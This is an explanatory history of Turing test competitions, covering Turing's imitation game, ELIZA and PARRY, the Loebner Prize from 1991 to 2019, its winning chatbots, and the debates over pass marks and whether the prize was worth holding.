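# Turing test competitions: the Loebner Prize and the 2014 Eugene Goostman claim

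## What did Turing propose, and what would count as passing?

Hugh Loebner, a New York theatre-equipment manufacturer, founded the Loebner Prize, which from 1991 to 2019 went each year to the computer program that judges found most human-like in typed conversation. In June 2014, Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at an event at the Royal Society in London. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy.

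Both contests go back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game he called the imitation game. People later called it the "Turing test" when using it to test machine intelligence.

### The imitation game

Turing wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He began with a game for three people and no machine. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator, called the judge in later contests, sits in another. The judge knows the two only as X and Y, asks them questions, and then has to say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly. If the judge asks about the length of his hair, he might reply that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the judge, and her best plan is probably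 to tell the truth, but it doesn't help to say she is the real woman because the man can say the same. Everyone communicates in typed text, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the judge can't identify them by voice.

Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the judge will "decide wrongly as often" as before. Later in the paper he gives the woman's part to a man, and the game takes the form most people now have in mind. A judge questions a human and a machine at the same time, knowing that one is a machine, and says which is which. This is a three-party test. In a two-party test, the judge questions a single hidden party and says whether it is human or machine. Turing also mentions something close to this, which he compares to the oral examination teachers use to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

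Turing chose typed conversation because it separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, so a machine's appearance does not count against it, and because it lets the judge ask about almost any field of human activity. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum, and a chess problem. His imagined respondent declines to write the sonnet, takes thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764, and gives an answer that is off by 100. Turing does not comment on the error, but he writes later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

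A longer sample dialogue gives a better idea of the standard Turing had in mind. The judge asks a witness who has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line. The witness says it wouldn't scan. The judge suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the witness answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The judge objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison. The witness now has to explain that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Each question depends on the answer before it, so a program relying on prepared lines would struggle by the second or third.

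### Where the pass marks come from

Turing never wrote rules for a contest. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury, points out in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that he fixed neither the length of a game nor the number of games, and did not require a time limit. Organisers who need a pass mark have had to derive one from two passages he wrote for other purposes.

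In his 1950 paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years programmers would get computers with about a billion binary digits of storage (some 125 megabytes) to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

The other passage comes from a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), between Turing, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In this version, a jury replaces the single judge. The jurors should not be experts on machines, and the machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of them. Each juror questions one hidden party at a time, which makes this a two-party test. Turing saw that jurors afraid of looking foolish might answer "machine" every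 time, so the jury has to judge repeatedly, and sometimes the hidden party is a man.

Warwick and his co-organiser Huma Shah take their pass mark from the prediction. In *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015), they concede that Turing wrote the sentence more as a forecast than as a rule, but argue that it contains a clear hurdle and is the only place where he stated parameters for his game. On their reading, a machine passes if judges fail to identify it in more than 30% of five-minute tests. They take the size and make-up of the panel from the broadcast. Since a jury is nominally twelve people, they consider about twelve non-expert judges enough. They also read much less into a pass than most people do. In their view, it has nothing to do with human-like intelligence and means only that a program held a short conversation well enough to fool a number of people.

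Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist and a referee at the first Loebner contest, holds that a machine passes only when judges identify it no better than chance (the indistinguishability standard). *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) attributes to Turing the reasoning that if nobody can tell an agent's behaviour from that of an intelligent agent, then the agent is for all intents and purposes intelligent. A judge who picks out the machine seven times in ten can tell the difference. Shieber therefore considers the 1950 prediction a much easier feat than passing, since it allows judges 70% accuracy instead of 50%, and after only a short conversation. He drew this distinction less sharply in 1994, when he still described the prediction as passing the test "at a reasonably sophisticated level".

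Suppose a program goes through thirty three-party tests and the judges misidentify it in ten. At 33%, it meets the 30% mark. But the judges were right twenty times, compared with about fifteen if they had guessed, so the program falls short of the indistinguishability standard. Thirty tests is also a small sample. Judges who guessed at random would be right at least twenty times in about one set of thirty tests out of twenty, and a program that fools only a quarter of judges in the long run would still fool at least ten in about one set out of five. Turing's sentence concerns the chances of an average interrogator, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that good evidence about such a chance takes a fairly large number of trials. The same entry treats the time limit and the percentage as adjustable settings, which Turing happened to fix in one forecast.

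The text supports Shieber's reading of the prediction as a forecast, not a rule of the game. It appears where Turing sets out his own beliefs before answering objections, next to a forecast that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Nobody takes that second forecast for a rule. The broadcast also supports Shieber's reading. Drawing on the surviving script, Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that Turing expected it to take at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with, in Newman's words, "no questions barred". The gap between this estimate and the fifty years in the prediction suggests that Turing had two different feats in mind, although he may have grown more cautious in the meantime.

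Shieber's chance-level standard is also a reconstruction. In the 1950 paper, Turing literally asks whether judges go wrong *as often* with a machine as they do when a man imitates a woman. For this reason, Jack Copeland, in an introduction to Turing's paper, treats the man–woman game as part of the scoring procedure. The program's ten out of thirty would match the men's result if they fooled the judge a third of the time, but not if they fooled the judge half the time. A "considerable proportion" of a jury might also be a third. Warwick and Shah have reasonable grounds for thinking that Turing would have accepted less than perfect indistinguishability, but their particular number is weakly supported because they take it from a guess about computing in the year 2000.

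### ELIZA and PARRY

Shieber also distrusts a low bar because one could argue that a program had already cleared it in the 1960s. Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote that program and explained how it worked in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966), hoping that the explanation would make it seem less magical.

ELIZA scans a typed sentence from left to right, picks the keyword with the highest rank, and applies one of that keyword's templates. In Weizenbaum's example, "It seems that you hate me", the keyword is "you", and one of its templates matches any sentence in which "me" appears somewhere after "you". The program splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". It drops the first piece, changes "you" to "I" and "me" to "you", and adds a stock phrase at the front to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The procedure doesn't use the meaning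 of "hate", so it would treat any other word in that position the same way.

When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints an all-purpose remark or returns to something from earlier in the conversation. In Weizenbaum's sample dialogue, a woman mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. The reply looks insightful, but the program's largest dictionary held only about fifty keywords when Weizenbaum wrote.

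Weizenbaum made ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can act as if he knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient says she went for a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", she assumes he has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum wrote that the speaker supplies the background knowledge and reasoning, and keeps attributing them to the other party.

ELIZA's conversations don't amount to passing Turing's test. The evidence that it fooled people is anecdotal, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, Turing's judge knows that one of the two hidden parties is a machine and questions them with that in mind. People who sat down to talk to a therapist had no such suspicion. ELIZA did show that a program needs very little to be convincing when the user is willing to fill in what it lacks.

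The next well-known case was PARRY, a simulation of a paranoid patient that Kenneth Colby and colleagues built at Stanford and tested in a quantitative experiment. The program classified each of the interviewer's sentences as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, and raised or lowered three variables representing fear, anger and mistrust. An insult raised anger and a threat raised fear. PARRY then chose a reply from lists of prewritten sentences based on these variables and the topic. If it recognised nothing in the input, it asked what the interviewer meant, continued with the current topic or changed the subject.

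Colby and Hilf (1972) describe the experiment in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews...*. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a real paranoid patient and the program PARRY over a teletype. The researchers then mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one of the two patients was a computer program, and asked which. Forty-one replied, and 21 of them were right. To answer the objection that psychiatrists know nothing about programs, the researchers sent the same pairs to 100 members of a computing society. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right.

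Both groups did about as well as chance, but the samples were small. The 95% range for the psychiatrists runs from roughly 36% to 66% correct, so the result is consistent with their being able to spot the program almost two times in three, which is close to the judges' score in the ten-out-of-thirty example.

The way the researchers collected the transcripts also helped PARRY. They did not tell the eight interviewers beforehand that a patient might be a program, so that nobody would ask irrelevant questions. According to Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974), an assistant also read the interviewers' messages to PARRY and retyped any that contained spelling mistakes, which PARRY would have handled badly. Colby prints the interviewers' comments beside the dialogue. When PARRY answered a question about the underworld with another question, the psychiatrist called this evasiveness "pretty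 characteristic" of paranoia. When it replied "No one has any power over gangsters", he noticed the non sequitur and suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly.

A program that cannot follow a conversation gives replies like these anyway, but the diagnosis made them look like symptoms. Shieber later named the trick "PARRY's finesse" and found it in the Loebner Prize. Weizenbaum responded at the time with a parody. He proposed modelling infantile autism with a typewriter connected to no computer, which would answer exactly as such a patient does, "not at all".

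Colby and Hilf wrote that the ideal judges would know both psychiatry and computing and would conduct the interviews themselves, and that their 1971 model, PARRY, would fail such a test. PARRY had reached the chance-level score that Shieber asks for, but its judges could not ask it any questions.

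## How did the Loebner Prize work, and how did programs win it?

In the first Loebner contest, the judges asked the questions themselves, unlike in Colby's experiment. The rules limited what they could ask, and those limits strongly influenced which program won.

### The contest of 8 November 1991

Loebner required only that a contest be held every year and that someone win a prize at each one. The Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, a Massachusetts centre for behaviourist psychology, handled everything else. The psychologist Robert Epstein organised the event, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired a prize committee that included Weizenbaum. According to Shieber, the committee realised early on that no existing program had any chance in Turing's game, so it added two rules.

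One rule limited the judges to a single subject in each conversation, chosen by the program's author or by the confederate (a hidden human who takes part alongside the programs). The other rule banned "trickery or guile" and required the judges to respond as they would to another person. In a meeting with the referees, someone suggested that judges consider whether they might say the same thing to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. By that test, a judge might ask whether Washington has any zoos, but not whether it is bigger than a breadbasket.

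The organisers also wanted judges with no special knowledge of computers. They recruited both the judges and the confederates through a newspaper advertisement. Seibel (1992), in *Turing Test, Etc*, reports that forty people answered it. At the interviews, applicants chatted with ELIZA on a laptop that had no cables attached. More than half said afterwards that they had been talking to a human.

Ten judges were to spend about fifteen minutes at each of ten terminals, six connected to programs and four to human confederates. On the day, at Boston's Computer Museum, three of the computers rented for the confederates could not communicate with the judges' terminals. After almost two hours of attempted repairs, the committee went ahead with two confederates and cut each conversation to about seven minutes to meet reporters' deadlines.

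Each judge ranked all eight hidden parties from least to most human-like, and the program with the best average rank won. Each judge also drew a line through the ranking to separate the machines from the humans. The line did not affect the prize, but only the line bears on Turing's question, because a ranking produces a winner even if every judge correctly identifies every program.

On average, the judges ranked both confederates above all six programs. The best program was PC Therapist, which Joseph Weintraub, a computer consultant from Queens, had entered under the topic "whimsical conversation". It won $1,500, and five of the ten judges classified it as human. Two judges took Colby's program, which discussed relationship problems, for a human, and a simulated seven-year-old fooled one judge. The programs on burgundy, dry martinis and small talk fooled no one.

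Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a confederate whose topic was Shakespeare, for a machine, though Epstein and Seibel both put the number at two. At least one judge did so because they thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. Mistaking a hidden human for a machine later became known as the confederate effect. By Shieber's figures, the judges were wrong in 3 of 20 verdicts about humans and 8 of 60 about programs, a slightly higher error rate for humans.

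Fooling five of ten judges would easily meet the 30% mark that Warwick and Shah later used. The equipment failure may have helped a little. The judges knew that at least two of the hidden parties were human, and the failure left exactly two, so a judge who mistook Clay for a machine had to call a program human to follow the instructions. Epstein calculated that this could have forced only two of the mistakes, so PC Therapist won at least three votes some other way.

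### Whimsical conversation

Weintraub got the idea for his program from playing with ELIZA. Like ELIZA, it repeated the user's words with the pronouns swapped, but it added jokes and sayings from a large database. One judge mentioned the unpleasant weather, said "Now I think I'm ready for some fun" and asked for a joke. The program replied that everybody talks about the weather but nobody does much about it, which is a reasonable answer. Then it asked why the judge needed to tell it "now you think you're ready for some fun".

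Discover (1992) credited PC Therapist with working out the grammar of each sentence. Hutchens (1996), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, concluded from later transcripts that it was probably little more than a descendant of ELIZA. The transcripts support him. When a judge ended a sentence with "aren't you?", the program repeated most of it and ended with "aren't i?"

A program that is supposed to discuss burgundy fails if it answers a question about vintages with a proverb, but the same answer is acceptable from a program whose topic is whimsy. Shieber saw this as PARRY's trick, with whimsy instead of paranoia as the excuse for senseless answers. Epstein made much the same point to Discover, saying that people tolerate nonsense from "wise men, poets, the mentally ill".

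The ban on trickery also protected the program. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked it. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later. The rules forbade that, so he suggested asking the same question several times, which they also forbade.

A program's persona could excuse only some of its bad answers. When a judge, Rose-Ann San Martino, asked the simulated seven-year-old what she was learning in school, the program answered, "As I said -- Hello I'm Lori". It answered a question about maths with "Acts are the way we make changes", and gave the same answer to a question about reading. A child might know nothing about either subject, but she probably wouldn't repeat that sentence. San Martino told Seibel that she had been talking to "either a really obnoxious person or a really bad program".

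### Winning without a fixed topic

The one-topic format lasted a few more years. According to Education Week (1994), the topics at the third contest included abortion, custom cars and pets, and referees walked around the room to keep the judges on topic. Weintraub won in 1992 and 1993. The 1994 winner, Thomas Whalen, had built a system that answered questions on a particular subject from prepared text, which suited a contest with one subject per terminal.

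In 1995 the organisers dropped the restrictions, and judges could ask trick questions or type nonsense. Hutchens reports that the programs did considerably worse. But the judges that year all worked in the computer industry, mostly as journalists, so it is hard to say how much of the decline came from the freer questions and how much from judges who knew what to look for. Free questioning brought the contest closer to Turing's game, but using specialists as judges took it further from his 1952 version, in which the jurors were not supposed to be experts on machines.

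Whalen now had to narrow the conversation without help from the rules. He had the program play a cleaner who could barely read and worked nights, and so knew nothing about books or newspapers and missed prime-time television. The cleaner's boss suspected him of stealing a radio, and the program brought this up as early as it could because Whalen hoped judges would ask about it.

This nearly worked with one judge. The cleaner complained of a bad stomach, and the judge asked whether he was taking Pepto, a stomach remedy. The program replied, "Of course not. I never stole nothing in my life." The word "taking" had presumably triggered an answer about theft, but a man under suspicion might be that touchy. A few lines later the program insulted the judge. When the judge asked why, it answered only "I don't know", "Huh?" and "Beats me".

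Whalen lost to Weintraub and attributed the loss to his refusal to use non sequiturs. He found that judges had less patience with "I don't know" than with an irrelevant remark. Weintraub's program, PC Therapist, made many irrelevant remarks. When a judge asked who Muddy Waters was, it replied with a saying that drinking only water and walking everywhere makes you live longer than you want to.

Hutchens, at the University of Western Australia, wanted to show how little the contest demanded. He gave himself one month, February 1996, to build a program that could win it, and began by reading the transcripts of all the earlier contests. Word-for-word repetition, he found, was what most often gave a program away, and long replies seemed more human than short ones. His program, HeX, handled each sentence roughly as follows:

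1. It searched for keywords and used a prepared reply if it had one that it had not used before.
2. If it found none, it checked for common tricks, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered with a joke.
3. Failing that, it generated a sentence word by word, choosing each word according to what had followed the previous two in a large body of text. It kept the result only if it met certain criteria, such as containing at least two keywords.
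4. As a fallback, it put part of the judge's sentence into one of hundreds of templates, so that "What is a glooble?" might produce "I don't know what a glooble is".

HeX won in 1996. Hutchens had given it his own life story and a cocky manner. He had read that a confederate in the 1994 contest was ranked the most human participant after being openly rude to the judges. When someone in his sample conversation asks HeX what it does, it replies, "Well, I know what I do, but I refuse to tell you!" Asked why, it says, "Does there have to be a reason?" This manner makes a program with nothing to say seem like a man being difficult, much as PARRY's failures seemed like paranoia.

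### ALICE and Mitsuku

Some later winners relied less on a character and more on having an answer for almost everything. Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* calls Richard Wallace's ALICE, which won in 2000, 2001 and 2004, "a very long list of canned answers". ALICE matches what the user types to an entry in the list, and the version Salon describes keeps no memory of earlier exchanges. A judge who asked follow-up questions, as the interrogator does in Turing's dialogue about the sonnet, should have been able to expose it quickly. Wallace defended the method by arguing that people mostly give stock answers too.

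Steve Worswick, a designer from Leeds, won five times with Mitsuku, in 2013 and every year from 2016 to 2019. He told BBC's *Robot Bores* that he preferred handcrafted rules to training on huge amounts of online text, and that writing the rules had taken fifteen years. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) records the answers these rules produced in that year's qualifying round. Mitsuku explained how to make toast, counted the letters in "abracadabra" correctly and recommended looking for love "On the internet".

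Mitsuku did badly on questions that needed some reasoning. Asked for the third angle of a triangle whose other angles are 90 and 30 degrees, it answered, "Earth is the third planet." It was also told that someone had to go to the toilet during a film "because it was too long", and was asked what was too long. Mitsuku asked whether it was worth going to, then gave a dictionary definition of "long".

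Programs still covered for their limits as PARRY had, but on a smaller scale. When asked "Have we met before?", Mitsuku replied that it spoke to so many people that it might have forgotten, which is a good excuse for a program that can't tell. The scoring rewarded such answers. Tutor got full marks for replying "Sorry, I'm not sure who" when asked who said "I have a dream". Tutor had the top score, 27 out of a possible 40, and Mitsuku got 25, but Mitsuku won the final.

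### The medals and the later format

The best program each year won a bronze medal and a cash award, even if it fooled none of the judges. The award was $2,000 at the third contest and $4,000 by 2011. Loebner also offered two larger one-time prizes, which no program ever won. The International Herald Tribune (2001) describes them as a silver medal and $25,000 for a program that fooled half the judges in typed conversation, and a gold medal and $100,000 for one that could also respond in speech and images.

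The 2011 rules, which the linguist Dennis Baron quotes, gave the silver medal to any program that fooled two of the four judges. When a judge questions a human and a program together and can only guess which is which, the program fools the judge half the time. The silver medal therefore came close to Shieber's indistinguishability standard, though with very small panels. A program that fooled one judge in four in the long run would have won silver in about a quarter of such contests. No program won it, which suggests that they fooled judges much less than half the time. Bruce Wilcox's Suzette, the 2010 winner, got one vote, according to an account that skwilcox posted on the news site Slashdot.

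By then the contest looked much more like Turing's game than it had in 1991. According to the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011), the organisers put twenty questions to each of thirteen entries, eliminated four, and had an audience of twelve staff and students choose four finalists from the rest. In the final, each judge questioned one program and one confederate at the same time, in 25-minute rounds, until every judge had questioned every program. The judges got all sixteen verdicts right. Four school pupils then judged the same programs in ten-minute rounds and also got every verdict right.

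The adult panel ranked Wilcox's Rosette first, which won it the bronze medal, but the panel of pupils ranked it last. With panels this small, the rankings reflect the judges as much as the programs.

The confederates also had to convince the judges that they were human. The writer Brian Christian, a confederate at the 2009 contest in Brighton, describes his approach in Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?*. He filled his replies with personal details and paid as much attention to style as to content. He had noticed that chatbots, which often assemble their replies from stored conversations, make sense from one line to the next but don't maintain a consistent identity. One had told him at different points that it was "happily married" and "still looking for love".

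No judge took Christian for a machine, and he won the award for the "Most Human Human", the confederate judges most easily identified as human. Clay had shown in 1991 that being well informed could count against a human. Christian's approach was harder for a program to copy, because the details had to stay consistent when a judge returned to them.

### How the prize ended

The contest never had a permanent host. Loebner had given the Cambridge Center $125,000 to hold until a program won the large prizes, but by early 2003 the centre was trying to return it. Its lawyer wrote that hosts and sponsors kept withdrawing because of material on Loebner's website, where he campaigned for legal prostitution. Salon reports that Loebner disputed this. He held the 2004 and 2005 contests in his New York apartment, and the contest then moved between several universities and other venues.

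In 2014 the British Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour (AISB) took over the contest and held it at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked as a codebreaker during the war. It kept the 25-minute conversations, and the first year had four judges, four confederates and four programs, according to St Mary's University (2014). Loebner died in 2016 and his funding ended, as the BBC's *The hobbyists competing to make AI human* reports. In *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* (2019), the organiser called the traditional format "unsustainable" because the event got so little public exposure at Bletchley Park that it was impossible to find sponsors.

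The last contest took place at Swansea University from 12 to 15 September 2019, as part of a public exhibition. It had seventeen chatbots and no confederates. Visitors tried out the chatbots and voted, and a jury also voted. Mitsuku won the prizes for most human-like and best overall chatbot (AISB, 2019). The visitors knew they were talking to machines, so their votes could show which program they found most human-like, but not whether any program could pass for a human. In 2020 the BBC described the competition as defunct.

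## Was the Loebner Prize worth holding?

Shieber thought PC Therapist deserved to win in 1991 because Weintraub had found a loophole in the rules and used it elegantly, but he also thought the contest was a mistake. Loebner replied to his critique in the same 1994 journal issue. Both men considered the winning programs primitive, but they disagreed about what a prize could do for a field in that state.

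### What a prize can do

Shieber set aside the dispute over whether behaviour can prove intelligence and assumed, for the sake of argument, that Turing's test is a good one. He then compared Loebner's prize with a successful one. In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight, and a team led by Paul MacCready won the prize in 1977.

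The Kremer prize had a clear purpose. Nobody was actively building human-powered aircraft in 1959, and the money led several teams to try. The task was also just beyond what engineers could do. They understood the aerodynamics, physiology and materials well enough that the winners needed no new basic discovery. By contrast, nobody ever won a Paris newspaper's prize for a human-powered flight to Versailles and back, which was offered at a time when flying one metre was enough to win an award.

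A task can also be too easy. In Salon's *Letters*, reader Mike Martucci recalled that the physicist Richard Feynman offered $1,000 in 1959 for an electric motor 1/64 of an inch on each side, hoping to encourage new methods of miniaturisation. An engineer won the prize the next year with small but conventional tools.

The stated purpose of the Loebner Prize, according to its application form, was to further "the scientific understanding of complex human behavior". Shieber couldn't see how it would do that. The contest had produced headlines such as "Computer fools half of human panel", and Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test until Dennett threatened him with a lawsuit. Dennett suggested that the contest might at least teach people some social psychology, but Shieber answered that nobody had designed it as a controlled experiment.

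Loebner said that his main purpose was to develop the Turing test itself. He said philosophers and computer scientists had discussed it for decades without anyone trying it, and he was nearly right. Colby's experiment with PARRY came close, but its judges could only read transcripts. Being first was a good reason to hold the contest once, but it doesn't justify holding it every year, as Loebner wanted.

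### Zoos and marmosets

Shieber argued that Turing's inference from conversation to intelligence fails once the organisers limit the topic, because judges can no longer ask about topics the program handles badly. Dennett had warned in 1985 that restricting judges' questions leads people to overestimate programs.

The limits on topics were also hard to draw, even with the test of whether someone might ask a stranger the question on an aeroplane. "Are there any dogs in Washington?" is odd, but asking whether there are *many* dogs sounds better. A question about marmosets in Washington is odd too, while one about marmosets in the Washington zoo seems fine, although one referee wanted to forbid it as not strictly about the city. During the contest, someone asked Cynthia Clay, the confederate who discussed Shakespeare, why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". While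 the referees worried about whether this was allowed, she answered "His brooding" and went back to Shakespeare.

Shieber traced these puzzles to a confusion between a domain and a task. Finance is a domain, while writing down a spoken request to transfer money is a task. Limiting the domain doesn't necessarily make the task easier, just as Charles Babbage would have gained nothing by designing his calculating engine to multiply only even numbers. A conversation about Washington can draw on what people know about animals, crime, food and architecture, so a program that could really hold one would need most of the abilities it needs for free conversation. The rule therefore made the test meaningless without making it much easier.

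The organisers did not intend the rule to apply every year. Epstein recalls in his chapter of *Parsing the Turing Test* (2009), which he edited with Roberts and Beber, that the committee considered holding an open-ended test perhaps every fifth year.

### Bigger springs

Shieber's best-known argument concerns an imaginary prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492 and awarded every year to whoever gets highest. The first winner wears springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the airfoil (the wing shape that produces lift), so everyone else builds bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, the committee's head announces that there has been little progress in human-powered flight. Shieber is mocking Epstein, who had said much the same about conversation programs after the 1991 contest. Shieber points out that in those years Leonardo da Vinci was studying anatomy and the flight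 of birds, which mattered in the long run but wouldn't have helped anyone win the next year's prize.

Loebner answered that this was why he insisted on an annual award. Someone who needs ten years can take them, knowing there will still be a prize at the end. But that guarantee is little use to a researcher whose program partly understands English if it then loses to one that tells jokes. Much the same thing happened in 1995 to Whalen, who refused to use non sequiturs, and Hutchens won a year later with a month's work.

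The $100,000 grand prize could have rewarded long-term work, since tricks were unlikely to win it. After the original committee left, however, Loebner required the winner to handle sound and images as well as text. Hutchens complained that this removed the main incentive for entering. In *Re: Turing Test question*, Loebner (2001) defended the requirement by pointing out that Turing had suggested buying sense organs for the machine. But Turing was discussing how to teach a machine, and for the game itself he chose typed text so that sense organs wouldn't matter.

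Loebner also defended the springs, arguing that if people had tried hard to fly with them, they might have understood stress and strain sooner. He wrote that Mozart, who complained in 1781 that the mail coach to Vienna had hurt his backside, would then have had a more comfortable ride. The contest had some useful by-products of this kind. Karl von Wendt, whose German company finished fourth in 2002 with a program called Elbot, told Salon that the event was much more entertainment than science, but that his company had learnt ways to improve the program from it.

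Shieber wanted Loebner to spend the money on something closer to a Nobel Prize. A committee from many fields would reward specific discoveries that contributed to Turing's goal, even if they gave no advantage in a current contest. Specialists would check the results first, and nobody would win in years without a deserving discovery. He rejected the idea of a contest with a narrower task because of what had happened at a series of US government conferences on extracting information from text. Entrants there had moved away from serious language processing towards spotting keywords and matching templates, because those methods suited the test.

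A prize of this kind can't be won with tricks that don't advance the field, but it relies on a committee's ability to recognise a real advance. Loebner declined the proposal. Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003) reports his reply that anyone was free to found a prize, and that he looked forward "with great anticipation to The Shieber Prize".

### After the restrictions

The 1995 contest dropped the restriction on topics, so judges could ask whatever they liked. In *Letters*, Loebner (2003) called the old restriction "horrible" and challenged his critics to explain how the contest now differed from the exercise Turing had described.

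Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist at Southampton, objected in *Re: Turing Test question* (2001) to a test that takes place on a single evening. He wrote that a machine should have abilities indistinguishable from a person's "for as long as it takes", and that many things can fool most people briefly. Harnad knew that the five-minute limit came from Turing and called Turing's sentence about it "downright silly", so his objection applies to Turing's forecast as much as to the contest.

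Hutchens noticed that the contest departed from Turing's design by letting judges watch each message as it was typed, so Hutchens had to fake typing speed, pauses and mistakes. Turing had wanted a teleprinter to keep out clues unrelated to what the players said.

These differences are fairly small, and Loebner could reasonably argue that his judges were now asking the kind of questions Turing had in mind. But the change didn't make the prize a better incentive. The programs were even less capable of free conversation than of conversation about burgundy, and someone still had to win each year. Hutchens concluded in 1996 that the contest met neither of Shieber's conditions, and that a program able to pass Turing's test "won't get written as a result of the Loebner contest".

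Programmers could also bring back a narrow topic by steering the judge towards it. *Human-Computer Conversation* reports that the 1997 winner, CONVERSE, was programmed with strong views on a lesbian couple whom President Clinton had welcomed to the White House the night before. A programmer can add an opinion on last night's news in a few minutes, even though it looks like general knowledge. CONVERSE narrowly beat an Australian entry that posed as a teenage castaway appealing for help over the internet.

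### The committee resigns

Dennett, who chaired the committee for the second, third and fourth contests, tried to reform the prize. He and the computer scientist Danny Bobrow proposed qualifying tasks, which Dennett compared to the "school figures" that ice skaters once had to perform. Programs would have to work out what pronouns referred to, for example, or handle arguments with an unstated premise. Only those that did well would go on to the public round, where they could try to win over the judges.

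Loebner rejected the plan. Dennett told Salon that he resigned because a carefully prepared proposal from the chairman had not been seriously discussed. The rest of the committee left too. To explain why the best laboratories stayed away, Dennett said that nobody enters a Ferrari in a race to the bottom of a mountain if the first car to drive off the cliff can win.

Loebner denied that he interfered. He wrote that the committee had unanimously accepted the requirement to hold a contest every year, and that he had left each year's host free to run it. But the terms of his gift, as he described them to Salon, also required that the rules be acceptable to him, which gave him a veto over this kind of reform.

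The qualifying tasks would have made it harder to win with jokes alone, though Shieber's experience with narrow tests suggests that programmers would soon have found tricks for pronouns as well. Later organisers used qualifying questions, but Mitsuku won in 2018 despite failing the pronoun question about the long film. Dennett's plan would have needed a minimum standard, and a sponsor willing to accept a year when no program met it.

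Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wanted the contest to stop. In 1995 he noticed a rule that the prize might be revoked if anyone used the name "Loebner Competition" without permission. He posted to two online newsgroups, hoping that someone would break the rule and end an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign". He offered $100 to the first person who got Loebner to revoke the prize, and said anyone could advertise this "Minsky Loebner Prize Revocation Prize" for free.

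Minsky had offered $100 to anyone who got Loebner to end the contest. According to Salon, Loebner reasoned that he would end it only when a program won the gold medal, so Minsky would owe the $100 to that program's author. Loebner then issued a press release announcing Minsky as a co-sponsor. This joke did not answer Minsky's complaint about publicity.

### Did Turing want anyone to hold a contest?

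Bernardo Gonçalves, a Brazilian scholar of Turing's work, thinks the competitions rest on a misreading of Turing's 1950 paper, which he takes to describe a thought experiment. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), he counts four versions of the imitation game in that paper, including one in which a machine imitates another machine. Someone planning a real experiment would settle on one version, but people normally vary the conditions in a thought experiment, as when a physicist imagines a stone falling from greater and greater heights until it is as far away as the moon. On this reading, Turing wanted to persuade people that machines could do things they considered exclusively human.

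Turing did write that the only satisfactory support for his prediction would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves treats this as rhetoric, because Turing goes straight on to propose research into learning machines. That reading seems strained, since Turing's sentence is plain. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing imagines someone proposing to try the game at once, with several judges and proper statistics. He replies that he is asking about imaginable computers, not the ones available in 1950, and doesn't say that such a trial would miss the point. His reply is close to Shieber's complaint that the contest came too early.

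Gonçalves also argues that programs like Weintraub's were never eligible for Turing's test. In a lecture from about 1951, Turing said that arranging a machine's experiences so that they produced a structure planned in advance would be "a gross form of cheating", almost like hiding a man inside. Gonçalves infers that a machine specially prepared for the test can't be a valid player, so nobody has ever seen a practical Turing test. He again excludes such machines in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025).

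Turing clearly hoped for a machine that learnt. But in his 1950 paper he wrote of "preparing our machine for its part in the imitation game", and he expected a machine programmed for the game to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose. He doesn't seem to have needed a rule against scripted programs. In a passage from the lecture quoted in *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024), he says that a machine built to handle a range of tests would give itself away by repeating the same sort of mistake. The simulated seven-year-old of 1991 did this when it gave the same answer about maths and reading.

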